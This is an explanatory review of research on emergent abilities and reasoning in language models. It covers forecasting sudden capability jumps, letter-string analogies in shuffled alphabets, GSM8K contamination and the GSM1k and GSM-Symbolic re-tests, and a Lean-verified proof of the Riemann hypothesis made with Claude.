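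The other method, from Snell and colleagues, fine-tunes small models so that the ability appears earlier, measures how the starting point moves with the amount of fine-tuning, and extrapolates to a model with none. The MMLU table above shows why this could work. Without fine-tuning, models below 10²² FLOPs show no sign of the ability. But as the number of fine-tuning examples falls from 64,000 to 16,000 to 6,400, the starting point rises towards 10²², so a forecaster who had only models below that size could estimate where it would be without fine-tuning.

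Some benchmarks suit such predictions better than others. *Signal and Noise* (2025) proposes judging a benchmark by its signal-to-noise ratio, which is how widely it separates good models from bad ones divided by how much a single model's score fluctuates during training. When this ratio is low, small models' scores are a poor guide to large models' scores.

Another approach predicts a large model's loss from small models, then predicts its abilities from that loss. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) show that the first step works even with models of 4 million to 34 million weights, but only with careful tuning. When they tried 4 combinations of training settings for each model size, they found no scaling law, and they needed 256 to get an accurate one. Poor tuning had also misled the researchers who compared frozen GPT-2 with fully trained networks. The second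 step is less certain. Lourie and colleagues cite evidence that models trained on the same data reach the same abilities at the same loss, which fits the results of Du and colleagues, but this doesn't show what those abilities will be at a loss that no model has reached. They also cite an earlier finding that as few as 39% of tasks scale reliably, and note that better metrics reduce the irregularities but don't eliminate them.

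Averaging over training runs may hide some sudden jumps. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that models trained the same way from different random starting points can fall into two groups, those that learn a task and those that don't. The average over many runs can then rise gradually with model size even though each run changes abruptly.

The clearest abrupt change in this literature happens during training. It involves induction, the ability to notice that a sequence is repeating and copy what came next the first time. If a text contains "Harwick 10:42" and later "Harwick" again, a model capable of induction will predict "10:42". *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) measured induction in Pythia, a family of public models, by how much better each model predicted random sequences when they were repeated. This advantage rose from 0.02 to 9.7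 nats between neighbouring checkpoints at about 1 and 2 billion training tokens, which means the typical probability of the right token became about 16,000 times higher. The nat scale is continuous, so a scoring cutoff did not cause the jump.

Howe also predicted when induction would form. He trained 30 small transformers that differed only in their random starting points, and watched for a component that attends to the previous token and usually forms before induction does. It appeared a median of 975 training steps before induction, about 15% of the run. Training loss predicted the order in which the runs would develop induction equally well, but only 50 steps ahead. Howe then fixed the settings of his prediction rule and tested it on 20 new runs, half with a wider model and half with a different artificial language. The predicted time range was correct for 19 of them.

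In a language where attending to the previous token was useful for other reasons, the same signal gave false alarms in all ten runs in which induction could not develop. Adding a second signal, an early rise in copying, eliminated the false alarms. The method therefore requires researchers to understand how an ability forms, which they rarely do. It also predicts timing within one training run of a tiny model, whereas Wei and colleagues compared models of different sizes.

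### Which jumps survive

Wei and colleagues' claim held up in part. The jumps they plotted are in the data, and Du and colleagues found jumps on MMLU that smooth metrics did not remove. But in arithmetic, smaller models appeared completely unable to add only because the tests were small and scored by exact match. The jump on MMLU does not depend on the metric in the same way, but it depends heavily on question format and practice, so it does not mark a size at which knowledge suddenly appears. On GSM8K, nobody has cleanly separated the effects of exact match, practice and real learning. The general claim that extrapolation cannot predict such abilities was too strong, although no method yet predicts them for most tasks.

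Smooth metrics are not always better for forecasting. Suppose that three models add long numbers with ten-digit answers, and each gets an average of one digit wrong per answer. The first makes its errors at random and gets about 35% of the sums completely right. The second always gets the same digit wrong, because it never learned to carry there, and gets none right. The third gets every digit wrong in one sum out of ten and makes no other errors, so it gets 90% right. To predict which model could be used for accounting, a forecaster needs to know how the errors are distributed as well as their average, and whether that distribution will change as the models grow.

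## Analogy problems in invented alphabets

In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Webb, Holyoak and Lu reported that GPT-3 solved several kinds of analogy problem at least as well as university students, without training for the task. Nature Human Behaviour published the paper in 2023, and other researchers soon found that GPT-3 failed many of the same problems when they shuffled the alphabet. Webb and colleagues replied that GPT-3 failed the shuffled problems mainly because it counted poorly. By late 2026 one newer model solved nearly all of them, although the shuffled alphabet it was tested on had been public for three years.

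### Letter strings and the claim about GPT-3

In a letter-string analogy, the solver sees a change to one row of letters and has to make the same change to another row. If a b c d becomes a b c e, what does i j k l become? Most people answer i j k m, because they take the rule to be "replace the last letter with the next one in the alphabet". The rule "replace the last letter with e" also fits the example and gives i j k e, but it is less abstract, and the studies below count that answer as wrong.

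Webb and colleagues used six types of change:

| Type | Example | Does the answer need a letter that isn't in the row? |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the sequence | a b c d → a b c d e | Yes |
| Successor | a b c d → a b c e | Yes |
| Predecessor | b c d e → a c d e | Yes |
| Remove a repeated letter | a b b c d → a b c d | No |
| Fix the sequence | a b c w e → a b c d e | Yes |
| Sort | a d c b e → a b c d e | No |

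They made some problems harder by adding further differences between the two rows, which they called generalizations. For example, the second row might have doubled letters or run backwards.

On these problems, GPT-3's odds of a right answer were 1.76 times those of 57 students. If the students had got half of them right, GPT-3 would have got about 64% right. GPT-3 and the students tended to do worse on the same types of problem. In a second format, the digit matrix, the solver fills the last cell of a three-by-three grid. If the rows are 2 3 4, 3 4 5 and 4 5 blank, the answer is 6. GPT-3 again did better than the average of 40 students, with an odds ratio of 1.88. It did about as well as people on word analogies, but worse than 54 students at judging which of two stories had the same causal structure as a third.

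Webb and colleagues acknowledged the weakness on stories, and that GPT-3 reasoned badly about physical objects and was somewhat sensitive to a problem's format. They still concluded that it had "a very general capacity" to find and extend patterns of relations in new problems. Their best evidence for novelty was the digit matrices, which they had invented for the study, so GPT-3 could not have trained on them. The letter strings were weaker evidence because GPT-3 might have trained on similar puzzles, which a number of web pages discuss. Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, quote Webb and colleagues admitting this to the journal's reviewers.

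The original scores were reproducible. Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, got similar letter-string results from GPT-3, although the people they recruited online did better on the simplest problems than the students had. The comparison with people therefore depends partly on which people take the test. De Varda, Saponaro and Marelli (2025) repeated the study under the original title with Mixtral-8x7B, whose weights are public. They confirmed the effects on digit matrices and stories, but Mixtral did not beat people on letter strings.

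### One problem in a shuffled alphabet

If GPT-3 had learned the idea of "the next one in the order", it should be able to apply that idea to an order it has never seen. Hodel and West tested this with counterfactual variants that used the following alphabet:

xylkwbfztnjrqahvgmuopdicse

Suppose that q a h v becomes q a h m. What does k w b f become?

1. The first three letters stay the same, and v changes to m.
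2. In the new alphabet, v is followed by g and then m, so m comes two places after v.
3. The rule is therefore to replace the last letter with the one two places later.
4. The last letter of k w b f is f, which is followed by z and then t. The answer is k w b t.

A solver who reverts to the ordinary alphabet, where h comes two places after f, will answer k w b h. One who copies the change literally will answer k w b m. People and the model can both see the invented alphabet throughout, so they don't have to memorise it.

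Hodel and West tested GPT-3 on 50 problems of each type, using the new alphabet and steps of two places. It solved fewer than 10% of the problems in four of the six types. It did much better at sorting and at removing repeated letters, the two types whose answers use only letters already in the row. A group of 121 students at the University of Washington did about as well on the modified problems as on the originals.

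The near-zero scores were on problems that combined a new alphabet with a longer step. Hodel and West also tested each change alone. With the ordinary alphabet and a step of two, GPT-3 solved about 30% of the extension problems and under 20% of the predecessor problems. With the new alphabet and a step of one, it did better than with both changes but worse than on the original problems. The unfamiliar order therefore lowered GPT-3's scores but doesn't fully explain its failures.

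GPT-3's success at removing and sorting letters was taken as a sign that it could handle a shuffled alphabet. This is weak evidence, especially in the case of removal, because deleting a repeated letter doesn't require knowing the order of the alphabet.

### Many alphabets and a better check

Lewis and Mitchell tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on a much larger set. They made 28 alphabets by moving 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters, and made others from non-letter symbols. They also had 263 people solve 14 problems each. The simplest problems used steps of one place, which avoids the mixture of changes in Hodel and West's main test. The table gives average percentage accuracy across all the alphabets, including the ordinary one.

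| Solver | No generalizations | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 75.4 | 35.8 | 31.7 | 26.0 |
| GPT-3 | 48.8 | 33.3 | 19.4 | 16.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 35.0 | 17.5 | 13.1 | 7.8 |
| GPT-4 | 45.2 | 27.1 | 21.9 | 19.5 |

On the simplest problems, people's accuracy stayed roughly constant across alphabets, while the models' accuracy fell, most of all with symbols. This difference shrank as problems got harder, because both people and models did badly even with ordinary letters. People and GPT-3 scored nearly the same on problems with one generalization, but the comparison slightly favors GPT-3 because only the people's average includes symbol alphabets, where their accuracy dropped.

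A model might fail these problems only because it can't work with the changed alphabet. To check this, Lewis and Mitchell asked each model for the letter just after or just before a given one. When the letters involved had moved from their usual places, GPT-4 named the next letter correctly every time and the previous letter 97% of the time. GPT-3.5 scored 95% and 75%. GPT-3 named the next letter in 82% of cases, but OpenAI withdrew it before the researchers could ask about previous letters. GPT-4, at least, could identify the next letter in the new alphabets, yet it failed more than half of the simplest analogies.

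### Moved blanks, new symbols and answer order

Lewis and Mitchell made two counterfactual variants of the digit matrices. One moved the blank from the last cell to a random cell, and the other replaced the digits with symbols. They recruited 301 people for these tests. The scores are again in percent.

| Solver | Original matrices | Blank moved | Symbols for digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 71.5 | 77.1 | 70.4 |
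| GPT-3.5 | 81.3 | 48.0 | 79.0 |
| GPT-4 | 81.0 | 47.7 | 79.2 |

Moving the blank lowered the models' scores by about 33 points but did not lower people's. When asked where the blank was in a simple matrix, GPT-4 gave the right position in all nine cases and GPT-3.5 in six, so GPT-4 had not simply lost track of it. The likely reason for the drop is that the original format puts the blank at the end, which suits a model trained to continue text. When the blank is in the middle, the model has to complete a row using entries that come later. A solver with a very general grasp of the pattern should still be able to do that, as people did.

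The symbol variant failed to refute the claim, and that result deserves as much weight as the successful challenges. GPT-4 lost less than two points when unfamiliar signs replaced the digits, so it was not relying on memorised strings of numbers. However, the researchers had to leave out problems in which the digits rise or fall, because symbols have no natural order. The variant therefore shows that models could apply a rule to new symbols when order didn't matter. This fits Hodel and West's finding that GPT-3 could still remove repeated letters in a shuffled alphabet. The models had difficulty when the order was new or the answer was in a new position.

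For the stories, Lewis and Mitchell kept the wording and reversed the order of the two possible answers. GPT-4 was right on all 18 problems when the correct story came first and on 13 when it came second. Webb and colleagues' data had shown a similar bias, with 16 right when the correct story came first and 11 when it came second. The 245 people recruited for Lewis and Mitchell's test scored 78% in either order. A preference for the first answer is a sign of a shortcut, but GPT-4's overall accuracy was still higher than people's, at 86%. It fell to 72% when the researchers reworded the correct stories to look less like the source, compared with 70% for people. Eighteen stories are too few to establish whether GPT-4 was more sensitive to the wording than people were.

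### The counting defence

Webb and colleagues answered the letter-string critics in 2024 with *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, which argues that a shuffled alphabet tests two abilities at once. The solver has to work out how far apart two letters are in an unfamiliar list before it can see the analogy, and language models were known to count badly. Psychologists call this extra counting step an auxiliary task demand. For example, a young child may fail a memory test because the instructions are too long, not because the child has a poor memory.

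To separate the two abilities, they let GPT-4 write and run short programs. They also recruited 99 people for problems with a step of one and 97 others for problems with a step of two. All the problems used Hodel and West's alphabet. Without being told how to use the programs, GPT-4 typically wrote code to look up each letter's position. In the problem worked above, a program that counts from 1 turns q a h v into 13, 14, 15, 16 and q a h m into 13, 14, 15, 18. GPT-4 then identified that the last number had increased by two and applied the same change to k w b f to get k w b t.

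With the tool, GPT-4 did about as well as the new participants. The error counts in the preprint imply that it solved 67% of the problems with a step of one and 50% of those with a step of two. The preprint used only 60 problems for each step size, so either score could easily be off by 12 points, and the test was too small to find a difference between GPT-4 and the participants.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025) added further checks when PNAS Nexus published the reply:

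- GPT-4 without the tool scored 21.7%. When it had the tool but was told not to run code, it scored 22.5%, so the improvement came from running code and not from some other feature of the set-up.
- Writing out its reasoning without code helped GPT-4 somewhat, but left it well below people.
- Asked directly for the distance between two letters no more than two places apart, GPT-4 was right only 10.8% of the time.

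The last figure is compatible with Lewis and Mitchell's finding that GPT-4 could name the next letter perfectly, because the two tasks require different skills. Naming the letter after v means finding v and reading the letter next to it. Recognising that v and m are two places apart means locating both and measuring the gap. Solving an analogy requires measuring the gap to discover the rule, then naming the right letter to apply it. The comprehension check was less thorough than it looked because it tested only how to apply the rule.

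The preprint's results on problems that extended a sequence by a step of two support the counting defence particularly well. GPT-4 with the tool got nine of the ten wrong, and in those nine it had assumed a step of one instead of using code to measure it. In the tenth it measured the step and answered correctly.

Lewis and Mitchell reject the defence. They argue that solving such a problem requires knowing only which letters come before or after others, not that b is the sixth letter, and that the inventors of letter-string puzzles deliberately excluded arithmetic on letters. The worked problem can indeed be solved without numbering the alphabet, but the solver still has to notice that m comes two places after v. That takes a little counting, and Hodel and West's longer steps made the counting harder. In Lewis and Mitchell's own simplest problems the steps were one place long, so the defence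 explains less there.

### What the children's results add

If poor counting were the whole explanation, a model that can navigate a new alphabet should also be able to solve analogies in it. Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?*, checked the two abilities separately. They tested 42 children aged seven to nine, 62 adults and four models newer than those in the first re-tests. Each solved short letter-string problems in the Latin alphabet, the Greek alphabet and an invented list of symbols. The models had to answer within ten tokens. The table gives percent correct.

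| Solver | Latin | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88 | 91 | 89 |
| Children | 62 | 66 | 67 |
| GPT-4o | 85 | 63 | 48 |
| Llama-3.1 405B | 79 | 74 | 27 |
| Claude-3.5 | 68 | 62 | 46 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 60 | 39 | 14 |

Three of the four models matched or beat the children in Latin, but all four did worse than the children with symbols. Stevenson and colleagues then asked the models to name the letter or symbol one or two places before or after a given one. Llama did well in Latin and Greek and badly with symbols, just as it had on the analogies, so difficulty finding nearby symbols could account for much of its failure. Claude-3.5 did well in all three alphabets, although its score on the analogies had fallen by 22 points. Models were also worse at finding items two places away than at finding neighbours, which helps to explain their trouble with longer steps. But they could usually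 name the previous item and still had trouble with analogies that depended on it.

Difficulty with counting and looking things up therefore explains part of the failure, though how much varies by model. However, the check tested only whether the models could find an item at a stated distance, not whether they could recognise the distance between two given items. GPT-4 was very bad at recognising distances. Claude-3.5 might have been too, in which case difficulty with counting and looking things up explains more of the failure than it seems to.

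### Whether the code tool repairs the test

Adding a tool is the reverse of an ablation. If the score rises, the model lacked something the tool supplies. To conclude that it lacked only the ability to count, we would have to know that the tool helps in no other way. But the code also converted an unfamiliar alphabet into whole numbers, whose order is probably the one that appears most often in a language model's training data. After the conversion, the worked problem is to find how 13, 14, 15, 16 became 13, 14, 15, 18, which is a familiar kind of number puzzle. The tool may have removed the problem's novelty as well as the need to count.

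Webb and colleagues anticipated this objection and reply that people also solve hard problems by restating them in familiar terms, that this is much of what analogy is for, and that GPT-4 chose the restatement itself. This is a good answer for the complete system, since GPT-4 with code received only the shuffled problem and worked out how to solve it. It had probably not memorised the answers either. In the preprint, its score was nearly the same with a second, newly invented alphabet, and an older version of GPT-4, trained before Hodel and West published their problems, did about as badly without code as the newer one.

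The conversion to numbers also helped with some types of problem much more than others. By the preprint's counts, GPT-4 with code solved 80% of the problems on four of the types, 6 of 20 sorting problems, and none of the 20 in which it had to fix a sequence. The zero overstates the failure, because most of those answers followed another rule that fitted the example, as many people's wrong answers do.

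Neither side tested GPT-4 with a tool that could report how many places apart two letters are, or which letter comes a given number of places after another, but could not number the whole alphabet. This would have been a cleaner test than code because GPT-4 would no longer have needed to count but would still have had to build the analogy in the unfamiliar letters. If its score had risen as much as it did with code, counting would have been the confound. A smaller rise would have meant that part of the gain with code came from working with numbers instead of letters.

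The reply shows that a low score on shuffled alphabets does not prove that a model can't reason by analogy. But the 2022 claim concerned GPT-3 working alone, and the reply used a later model with a programming tool. It does not justify calling GPT-3's capacity "very general", since a solver that needs help with any unfamiliar order has a narrower ability than those words imply. Counting also does not obviously explain the moved blanks or the bias towards the first story, neither of which the reply discusses.

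### Newer models on the same alphabet

In *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models* (November 2026), Long, Xu and Parhi gave five recent models Webb and colleagues' shuffled problems, apparently without a code tool. Each model answered 600 problems with a step of one and 600 with a step of two. GPT-5.4 ran at high reasoning effort, which lets it work through a problem at length before answering, and the others ran at their default settings.

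| Model | Step of one, % | Step of two, % |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.2 | 97.3 |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.5 | 85.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3 | 62.7 |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7 | 29.5 |

Participants in Webb and colleagues' study averaged 51.5% with a step of two. Four of the five models beat that figure, and GLM-5.3 fell well short. The amount of reasoning also matters: GPT-5.4 scored 89.3% with a step of one at its low reasoning setting. Reasoning settings were not matched between companies, so the rankings in the table reflect the settings as much as the models. Fixing a sequence was again a common weak point. With a step of two, Kimi-K3 solved 48% of those problems, GLM-5.3 7% and Qwen3.8-27B 3%.

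Unlike the 2023 results, these scores carry a risk of contamination. All 1,200 problems use the single alphabet that Hodel and West published in 2023, and Webb and colleagues put their problem sets online in 2024. The newer models may have been trained on the problems, on papers that explain them, or on similar exercises. GPT-5.4 solved at least 93% of every type with a step of two, including the sequence-fixing problems on which GPT-4 with code had often applied a different valid rule. Either better reasoning or prior exposure to the intended answers could explain that result. The weak scores of GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8-27B show only that publishing the problems online does not guarantee that later models will solve them.

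Testing on a newly shuffled alphabet is an easy remedy. There are about 4 × 10²⁶ ways to order 26 letters, and a tester can shuffle a new alphabet just before the test, as Webb and colleagues did for their own check in 2024. Long and colleagues leave other alphabets to future work. They also did not test symbol lists, generalizations or new human participants, and they caution against reading a high score as evidence of general reasoning ability.

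The claim held up in part for GPT-3. The model matched or beat students on letter strings in the ordinary alphabet and on digit matrices that it could not have memorised, and other teams obtained similar scores. But it could not reliably solve letter-string problems when the alphabet was reordered.

The claim that language models can solve such analogies in an unfamiliar alphabet failed in the first re-tests for GPT models working without tools. It is probably true now of the best newer models, but no test with a fresh alphabet has confirmed this yet. Stevenson and colleagues went further than the other critics and agreed with an earlier suggestion that robust analogical transfer is uniquely human. GPT-5.4's scores make that view hard to defend for letter strings, unless contamination explains them.

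## School arithmetic problems written afresh

Writing new word problems takes people more time than shuffling an alphabet. GSM8K, the best-known collection of school arithmetic problems, had been public for over two years when the data company Scale AI spent about $180,000 on a replacement test. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, while the leading models did about as well as before. Researchers at Apple instead altered the existing problems and inferred from the lower scores that language models do not truly reason, but that inference has held up less well than the original GSM8K scores.

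### How GSM8K came to stand for reasoning

OpenAI released GSM8K in 2021. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju et al., 2021) describes it as about 8,500 problems that a bright middle school student should be able to solve. Each problem takes two to eight steps and needs only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. In one, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people. The solver first finds that she baked 8 dozen cookies, then converts this to 96 cookies, and then divides by 16 to get 6 per person.

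The sums are easy, so the difficulty lies mostly in understanding the story and planning the steps, and a good score therefore looked like evidence of reasoning. Cobbe and colleagues avoided problems that differed only in superficial details, so that a model could not pass the test by reusing the solution to a training problem. They also found that writing out the steps helped. A version of GPT-3 with 6 billion parameters scored 20.6% when fine-tuned to show its working, but 5.2% when fine-tuned to give only the answer.

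Cobbe and colleagues extended the trend in their results, an extrapolation they called naive, and estimated that a model fine-tuned in this way would need 10¹⁶ weights to solve 80% of the problems, about 57,000 times as many as the largest GPT-3. By 2024, Google's Gemma 2 scored 85% with 9 billion weights, and the top models scored over 95%. Training methods had improved a great deal by then, but the test problems had also been on the web for three years, so some of the improvement might have been memorisation.

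### Matching the new problems to the old

In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) compared models on GSM8K and on a new set of problems called GSM1k. To build GSM1k, they showed each writer three GSM8K problems and asked for an original one that took a given number of steps to solve. Writers could not use language models. Other people then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded it if the answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 passed both this check and a further quality check.

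A lower score on GSM1k is a sign of memorisation only if the new problems are no harder than the old ones. Zhang and colleagues therefore matched the two sets in two ways and compared them in three more:

| Check | Result | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Number of steps | Writers received the same mix of step counts as in GSM8K | The counts for GSM8K were estimates |
| Size of the answers | The team dropped 170 problems to match GSM8K, leaving 1,205 | It matched only final answers |
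| Picking the one new problem out of five | People succeeded 21.83% of the time, against 20% for guessing | Problems that look alike can differ in difficulty |
| Problems solved by people in 15 minutes | 4.07 on average for GSM8K and 4.36 for GSM1k | Only 14 people took part |
| Models trained on data from before GSM8K | GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B scored about the same on both | Models of that generation solve few such problems |

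None of these checks is decisive alone. With only 14 people, the timed test could easily have missed a 10% difference in difficulty. The models' results are more convincing evidence that GSM1k is not harder than the original set. If it were, nearly every model should have done worse on it, but many did about equally well on both sets, including some with middling scores. Several of Anthropic's Claude models did slightly better on GSM1k.

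### Which models did worse

The largest drop was 8 points. Microsoft's Phi models and Mistral's models did worse on GSM1k at almost every size, and the Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama families showed the same pattern more weakly. A drop of two or three points in one model could be chance, since each set has only about 1,200 or 1,300 problems, but chance is unlikely to explain drops across a whole family. The leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic showed little or no drop.

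Zhang and colleagues then looked for direct signs of memorisation. For each model they calculated the average log-probability per character of the GSM8K test problems,

(1/c) Σ_i log p(x_i | x_1, …, x_(i−1))

where x_i is the i-th token and c is the number of characters. A model that has trained on a text usually finds it more predictable, which raises this value. Models with higher values tended to have larger drops, with a rank correlation of 0.36. (The paper's abstract calls the same figure r², which would imply a much stronger link.)

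A correlation of 0.36 leaves most of the variation unexplained, and some models did not fit the pattern. Llemma, whose training data is public and contains a few GSM8K problems, assigned high probability to the test, but its score hardly dropped. Math-Shepherd, a Mistral model with extra training on mathematics, had one of the largest drops, although it did not assign the test especially high probability. Zhang and colleagues suspect that its training conveyed information about correct GSM8K solutions without including the problems. Training on the test task may also have inflated some scores, since Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that giving older and newer models the same task training nearly closed the GSM8K gap between them.

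Phi-2 shows that a model can be overfit and still solve new problems. It scored 6 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, but it solved more than half of the GSM1k problems, about as many as Llama 2 70B, a model over 25 times its size. If it had only memorised answers, it would have solved almost none, because the answers are whole numbers and the problems aren't multiple choice. Most of its GSM8K score therefore reflected real skill, and a few points reflected familiarity with the test.

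The same reasoning may explain why the leading models' scores did not drop. They may have trained on leaked problems too, but a model that can solve a problem anyway gains nothing from memorising it. Zhang and colleagues favour this explanation over more careful filtering of the training data, because Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family with no sign of overfitting, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone.

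GSM1k rules out sample contamination but not domain contamination. Its writers imitated GSM8K as closely as they could, so a model trained on a hundred thousand similar exercises would do well on both. The results show that models could solve new problems of a familiar kind, but not how far the skill extends to other kinds of mathematics.

GSM1k can no longer serve as a hidden test. Scale AI had promised to publish it by June 2025, and the *gsm1k* dataset is now public. Scale AI's *Math* leaderboard, which used the problems to rank models, has been labeled "deprecated" since January 2025.

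### New names, numbers and clauses

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K test problems into templates with blanks for the names and numbers. They filled in each template 50 times to make 50 versions of the test, and ran 25 models on every version.

They also made some problems longer. In one template, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so a 60-minute call costs $31. An added clause lowers the price to $0.30 after 25 minutes, which makes the answer $24. A second added clause gives a 25% discount on bills over $10, which makes it $18.

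The last variant, called NoOp, adds a clause that should not affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The intended answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

The table gives percent correct for six of the models.

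| Model | 100 original problems | New names and numbers | Two relevant clauses added | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53.0 | 41.4 | 8.9 | 11.2 |
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B, instruction-tuned | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, instruction-tuned | 74.0 | 74.6 | 28.3 | 18.6 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

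Changing only the names had less effect than changing the numbers. Scores also varied between the 50 versions of the test, by more than 12 points for Gemma 2 9B. Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesised that language models cannot do genuine logical reasoning and instead copy reasoning steps from their training data.

### Was the drop from new numbers real?

The variation between versions is weak evidence for that hypothesis. In *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts), Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov point out that some variation is inevitable if a model occasionally makes mistakes. If a model gets each of N problems right with probability p, independently of the others, the variance of its number of correct answers is Np(1 − p). For 100 problems and p = 0.8, the standard deviation is 4 problems, and the best and worst of 50 versions should typically be about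 18 points apart, which is more than the observed gaps.

The critique also tested whether each model did worse on the variants than on the originals. Of the 25 models, three did significantly worse and one did significantly better. Two of those four results may be due to copying errors in the original paper. That paper gives the plain and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B the same score and spread on the variants, 74.6 ± 2.94, although they differ by 13 points on the originals. The two versions of Gemma 7B also have the same score.

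New runs are therefore more informative than further analysis of the published figures. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the open models and used a statistical model that allows some templates to be harder than others. They found a significant drop in eight models, which did not include plain Gemma 7B.

The ICLR Blogposts critique also found that the variants use larger numbers than the originals. When the critics accounted for this, the drop was no longer significant for four of the eight models. In one problem about toys, the original has 14 bouncy balls, but the template allows only values from 85 to 200. The critics estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three of that problem's sums right 82.1% of the time with the template's ranges and 86.6% with ranges closer to the original. That 4.5-point gap is close to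 the model's overall drop of 5.9 points, though it comes from a single template.

Mirzadeh and colleagues had checked for arithmetic errors and found that they were rare. Gemma 2 9B got 98.9% of its individual calculations right on GSM8K and 98.3% on the variants. On a problem with four calculations, that difference lowers the chance of getting them all right by about 2 percentage points, but the model's score fell by 8. Długosz and colleagues also could not attribute this model's drop to larger numbers. The drop disappeared when they reworded the worked examples in the prompt, so they suspected that the model had learned to rely on the usual GSM8K format.

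In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accepted that their results were not significant under their critics' assumptions. But they argued that someone who truly understands a problem should solve it every time, whatever the names in it, so any variation is a sign of poor understanding. This standard is reasonable for an ideal reasoner, and Gemma 2 9B fails it even when only the names change. But a person who sometimes misreads a question also fails it, so failing it doesn't show that a model cannot reason.

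The critics' results have limits too. With only 100 original problems, chance can move the score of a model that gets 85% right by about 7 points either way, so a simple test will often miss a real drop of 5 points. The ICLR Blogposts critique compared sets of seven models from different families and found weak evidence of a general decline. Some models probably do slightly worse with new numbers, partly because the sums are harder. The drops are similar in size to those on GSM1k and far too small to show that the models were only copying.

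### Was the irrelevant clause really irrelevant?

The NoOp drops are much larger, and the ICLR Blogposts critique found them significant for every model, but their meaning is disputed. School problems seldom mention a number for no reason, so a solver might assume that the small kiwis should be left out of the total. Mirzadeh and colleagues gave no human scores for comparison and have not released the NoOp problems.

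*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), posted on the forum LessWrong, describes an attempt to recreate the irrelevant clauses. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 945 usable clauses in the style of the published examples, but GPT-5.5 judged only 117 of them truly irrelevant, including "4 of the boys are siblings of some of the girls". It rejected one that gave the weight of the same bags last season, which a reader might take as a second valid weight.

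The researchers tested Claude Opus 4.6, the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 and the version of GPT-4o that was current when the Apple paper appeared. With all 945 clauses, accuracy fell by almost the same amount as in 2024. With the 117 that passed, it fell by 0 to 2 points, not distinguishable from zero. Since GPT-4o was in both studies, its original 32-point drop may have come largely from ambiguous wording.

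However, a language model chose which clauses to keep, and it may have rejected the ones that cause language models to make mistakes. A second judge, Claude Opus, kept 36% of the clauses, and the drops in accuracy were still indistinguishable from zero, but people would have been better judges. Ambiguity also doesn't explain every error in the original study. One problem asks what Liam should pay now for school supplies and mentions that prices were 10% lower last year. Last year's prices are irrelevant to the question, but OpenAI's o1-preview, a strong model in 2024, took 10% off today's prices and answered $261.90 instead of $291.

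Newer models score well on the other variants. In the original study, o1-preview already scored 94% on problems with two relevant clauses added, while most of the small models scored below 50%. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* treats the benchmark as saturated, meaning scores are too close to the maximum to separate the best models.

### A proof that no training data contained

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, explains that the hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. It states that all the function's non-trivial zeros lie on a single line, which tightly limits the error in estimates of how many primes there are below a given number.

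Alpöge published the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports four checks, which finished the next day without errors:

1. All 175,187 files compiled.
2. The theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms, so the code contained no hidden assumptions.
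3. Lean's kernel, the small core program that verifies proofs, accepted every file again.
4. A second kernel, which other programmers had written independently, accepted everything the theorems depend on.

According to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), the Lean community also certified that the code proves the hypothesis as stated in the community's mathematics library.

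This settles whether AI models can do new mathematics. Nobody had a proof before, so Claude could not have memorised one. The result also meets Chollet's stricter standard of novelty, since the solution was new to the developers as well as to the model. The scoring can't have overstated the model's ability, because Lean rejects a proof with any invalid step. But Alpöge guided the work for months, so the proof doesn't measure what Claude can do alone. Torres also summarises a Quanta Magazine article in which Konstantin Kakaes contrasts this guided work with 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of them from a single prompt.

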